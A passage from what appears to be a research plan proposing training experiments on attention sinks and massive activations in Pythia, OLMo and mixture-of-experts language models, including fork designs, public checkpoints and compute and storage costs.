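With $s=0.1$, a tenth of the gradient passes back. A comparison fork would scale the gradient by the same factor at a random later position. Another fork could set $s=3$. If the activations respond to gradient pressure, they should grow larger in this fork than in the control. If the gradients are only needed to train early layers to make the first token constant, tripling them should have less effect.

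A cap on the writer weights should limit $w_c\cdot z_1$, the product of each channel's weights and the first token's hidden units, in every layer by removing any excess after each training step. Capping the total norm of the weights would probably not work, because channels with similar norms can have very different activations, depending on how well their weights line up with those hidden units. The cap should cover all channels, since growth could otherwise move to the uncapped ones. A variant that caps only the three largest channels would test the claim by McClendon and colleagues that the sink re-forms on other channels.

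*Transient Reserves* clamped the three largest channels in finished models to zero or to their median at every layer, and compared the effect with that of clamping three random channels. During training, a clamp would also block the gradients through those channels, which would confound two of the links.

A sigmoid gate with zero weights has a value of 0.5, so adding it at the start of the fork would halve every head's output. Using $2\sigma(x W_g)$ instead makes the initial value exactly 1. The gate is still the weakest test in the table because it changes two links at once.

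### Whether early settings have lasting effects

A setting can affect the finished circuit by acting throughout training or only during a short early period. To tell these apart, researchers could switch one setting at step 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 and then train to the end. They would switch it in both directions, for example by adding a gate to an ungated model and removing one from a gated model.

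If only the current setting matters, each switched model should end up like one trained with the new setting throughout, unless the switch came too late for it to adjust. If there is a critical period, the setting during that period should determine the result, even if the setting changes later. Plotting final sink strength and activation size against the switching step would distinguish these two cases. A flat line would mean that training history hardly matters, while a sharp change near onset that persists with longer training would mean that it does.

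Each switch also disturbs the model, so each needs its own control. A gate that has been closing heads should move towards 1 over a few hundred steps rather than be removed at once. Changing the optimiser discards AdamW's running averages, so the control is a fork that keeps AdamW but resets those averages to zero.

Another experiment would test whether Adam actively keeps outliers aligned with single channels or only aligns them during their early growth. After the outliers have formed, researchers would rotate the whole residual stream, using the modified normalisation of Elhage and colleagues, and then resume training with fresh optimiser averages. The rotation would spread the outliers over many channels. If Adam actively maintains the alignment, large values should concentrate in single channels again, probably different ones. If alignment only arises during early growth, they should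 stay spread out.

Changing the learning rate and weight decay separately would test whether noise or a persistent push sustains the writer weights. The table gives the predicted limit of the norm relative to an unchanged run, assuming a constant learning rate and a push inversely proportional to the activation.

| Learning rate | Weight decay | Limit under noise | Limit under a persistent push |
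|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Same | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Same | Double | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Double | Double | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Half | Double | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Doubling both settings is the clearest test, because it leaves the limit under noise unchanged. The 51M model is large enough for this test. At half the usual learning rate, it would reach about 95 percent of its limit in 40,000 steps. A result between the two columns would suggest that both mechanisms contribute, or that the push depends on the learning rate.

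### What selects the channels

In most of the extra Pythia runs, the seed changes both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. The training code shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences, so different seeds produce different sequences, not just the same ones in another order. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore prefer the term "batch composition" to "data order".

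Researchers can already use public models to test whether the initial weights or the data order determines which channels become outliers. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, three additional 160M runs vary only the data order and three vary only the initial weights. If the initial weights determine the channels, the runs with the same weights should share their largest outlier channels. If the data order does, we should see this overlap in the runs with the same order instead. If small differences in either can change the outcome, neither group should share many of these channels.

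If three of this model's 768 channels were picked at random in each run, two runs would share at least one channel only 1.2 percent of the time, and a group of three runs would contain such a pair about 3.5 percent of the time. One shared channel would therefore suggest that the selection is not random, and finding the same three channels in every run of a group would be decisive evidence.

To find out when it becomes fixed which channels will be outliers, researchers could save a run at steps 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, then train several copies from each checkpoint, each with a new data order. The outlier channels are fixed by the first checkpoint whose copies all end with the same ones.

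Predicting which large channels survive requires many runs. Pythia-410M has ten, but van der Wal and colleagues identify seeds 3 and 4 as outlier runs with spikes in the loss. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which follows how the ten runs learn grammatical agreement, shows that measuring performance alone can miss such problems. In seed 3, the internal mechanism was disrupted and later recovered, while agreement performance held up. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to handle agreement. An analysis should report these two runs separately, which leaves eight for the main comparison.

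The prediction could use measurements of each channel at step 16,000, such as its size, writer weights, normalisation gain, preconditioned push, and how much of its activation comes from one hidden unit. Researchers would fit the prediction on five runs and test it on the other three. It would count as an explanation only if it beat a simple ranking of channels by size on those three runs.

An intervention could then test whether early size decides which channels survive. It would fork a new Pythia-410M run at step 4,000 and rescale the writer weights of the third- and fourth-largest channels so that their activations swap ranks. If early size decides survival, the channel now in third place should last. If the original third channel regains its rank, some other property must matter. The run must be long enough for the fourth channel to collapse.

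### Why the activation declines

In the 51M model, the massive activation fell late in training while its writer weights kept growing. Apart from the token's embedding, the activation $m$ is the product of all the writer weights below that layer, $w$, with their inputs at the sink token, $z$:

$$m = w\cdot z = \|w\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta.$$

The activation per unit of writer norm is therefore $\|z\|\cos\theta$, which fell by about 24 percent. $\|z\|$ should fall if decay shrinks the weights that produce the hidden units, and $\cos\theta$ should fall if noise adds writer weights that are not aligned with the inputs. Measuring both at saved checkpoints would show which changed more.

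A fall in $\|z\|$ could still come from changes in the gate and up-projections or in the normalisation gains. To tell which, researchers could copy each in turn from the peak checkpoint into a later one and recompute the activation. The part that restores most of $\|z\|$ is the likely cause, though parts from different checkpoints may not work well together.

Forks can then test the cause during training by repeating the weight-decay experiment of McClendon and colleagues in five versions: decay on all weights, on none, on all except the writer weights, on all except the gate and up-projections, and on all weights with the gains frozen. The third and fourth versions would need a model with separate gate and up-projections, as Llama models have. If shrinking hidden units cause the decline, removing decay from the gate and up-projections should prevent it, but removing decay from the writer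 weights should not.

### Larger models and mixtures of experts

Unlike the 51M model, a fully trained Pythia model may have no comparison channel as large as the leading ones. Researchers could instead fork such a model and compare changing a single channel with changing the whole leading group, where both changes alter the token's RMS by the same amount.

Pythia 1B would be a convenient model to test next, by doubling its largest channel and, separately, spreading the same increase across several channels. If both changes were corrected as quickly as in the 51M model, the correction would not depend on having many similar channels. If only the single-channel change were corrected, the largest channel would have a distinct role.

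In a mixture-of-experts model, the router is another step in the chain, so the log should include its scores for the first token and the output of each expert. A useful fork would block the router from sending the first token to the experts that have begun to amplify it. If other experts start to amplify the token during the fork, the role is not tied to particular experts. If the activation stays small and the sink weakens, the circuit depends on the blocked experts.

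To test whether mixtures of experts form sinks more gradually than dense models, researchers would have to train both on the same data with the same batch size and learning-rate schedule. They would need several seeds of each, since Xu compared single runs, and any effect of architecture should exceed the variation between seeds. A run of 20 billion tokens might be too short, since OLMo 1B had no sink heads at 52 billion.

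Su, Sun and colleagues have already compared two sizes of hybrid models with a single softmax layer. In both, the sink and the activation peak ended up on the same token in every case, although the training budgets differed. They recorded results only every 1 billion tokens, which is too infrequent to show whether the sink or the peak came first.

### What the public checkpoints allow

Some of these experiments need no new training. The table compares the main public models.

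| Public models | Runs | Checkpoints | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14M to 410M | 10 per size | 154 per run, from step 0 | Comparing seeds and following channels to 300 billion tokens |
| Pythia 160M with separate seeds | 6 | 154 per run, from step 0 | Separating initial weights from data |
| Pythia 160M, retrained | 1 | Every 50 steps in an early period | Order of appearance |
| Pythia 1B | 1 | 154, from step 0 | Forks of a larger model |
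| OLMo 1B | 1 | From 2 billion tokens | Sinks that form late |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 1 | From 20 billion tokens | Later growth in a mixture of experts |

Pythia has the best coverage of early training, with checkpoints at steps that double up to 512 and then every 1,000 steps. Xu's comparison of onset times skips the public checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, so part of the finer comparison is already possible. According to the model card for *pythia 70m*, all eight sizes from 70M to 12B saw the same data in the same order. However, the web guide *Pythia* reports that the original 6.9B and 12B models used a different initialisation, which weakens comparisons with the smaller ones.

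Checkpoints a thousand steps apart are still too coarse to show the order in which outlier weights, outlier activations and attention sinks appear. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* offers a better first test. It retrains the model for 10,000 steps to capture an early change in performance on a language task that the public checkpoints missed, and it includes a checkpoint every 50 steps through that period. Performance was lowest at step 2,850. If the period also covers the onset of the sink, researchers could find when all three appear in a single run before training any new models.

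Van der Wal and colleagues also mention ten GPT-2 runs, with 124 or 355 million parameters and 600 checkpoints each. These runs could show whether the order is the same in a model that builds its sink from position vectors and query biases.

To continue a forked run exactly, the training code must load the weights, AdamW's averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the random-number state and the next batch of data. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* includes the optimiser averages. According to the *Pythia* guide, many of the original-format Pythia repositories now include them too, and those sampled for the guide also contain the schedule position and random state. EleutherAI has also published the shuffled data orders.

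Some newer releases continue this practice. The *Deep Ignorance Model Suite*, made to study the removal of dangerous knowledge from training data, includes optimiser states in the same format. Xu's OLMo and OLMoE comparisons needed only weights, so they don't show whether optimiser states are available for those models. Anyone planning forks of them should first check that the states exist for the steps they need.

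If the optimiser state is missing, a fork of several thousand steps could still start from the weights alone, as long as its control restarted in the same way. With the usual settings, AdamW's averages cover only about the last 10 and 20 steps, so they soon build up again. Tests that last only 200 or 300 steps, or that measure the optimiser's updates directly, need the original state.

### What the experiments would cost

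A common estimate of training compute is $6ND$ operations for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens. Each token needs about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For 410 million parameters and 20 billion tokens,

$$6 \times (4.1\times10^8) \times (2\times10^{10}) \approx 4.9\times10^{19}.$$

A processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second would take about 137 hours. This estimate leaves out computing the attention scores, which could increase the time by as much as a quarter for texts of 2,048 tokens.

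| Work | Operations |
|---|---|
| Five base runs, 410M parameters, 20 billion tokens each | 2.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 54 forks of 2,000 steps (six versions, three starting points, three seeds) | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| One setting switched at five steps in both directions, 160M parameters, one seed | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Learning-rate and decay test, 51M parameters, five settings and five seeds | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Five decay forks of 8,000 steps, about 51M parameters | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
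| One 2,000-step fork of Pythia 1B | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| One 410M run to 300 billion tokens | 7.4 × 10²⁰ |
| One 70M run to 300 billion tokens | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| One dense 1B run to 264 billion tokens | 1.6 × 10²¹ |

The 54 forks include a control and the five changes in the table of predictions. Together with the base runs, they would take about 61 days on one such processor, or just under eight days on eight. The tests of the late decline and those that distinguish noise from a persistent push need so little compute that they could come first.

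Storage is a larger concern for the base runs. Weights and AdamW's two averages take 12 bytes per parameter in 32-bit format, or 4.9 GB per checkpoint. Two hundred checkpoints for each of five seeds would take 4.9 TB. Each run could save 120 of its 200 checkpoints in the first 3,600 steps and spread the other 80 over the rest of training. A mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters would need 84 GB per checkpoint, even if only 1 billion parameters were active for each token.

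Runs of 20 billion tokens would be too short to show the late concentration into a few channels. In Pythia-410M, 20 billion tokens correspond to about step 9,500, and the concentration was still far from complete at step 16,000, after 34 billion tokens. Following this process to 300 billion tokens would take 15 times as long per seed as a base run, or about 85 days on the same processor.

Studying the late changes in a 70M model would take less compute than in a larger one. McClendon and colleagues found a few isolated large channels in fully trained Pythia models from 70M upwards, and a full run at 70M takes only about 2.6 times as much compute as a 410M base run. Researchers can observe the late changes at larger sizes in public Pythia checkpoints, so only interventions require new long runs.
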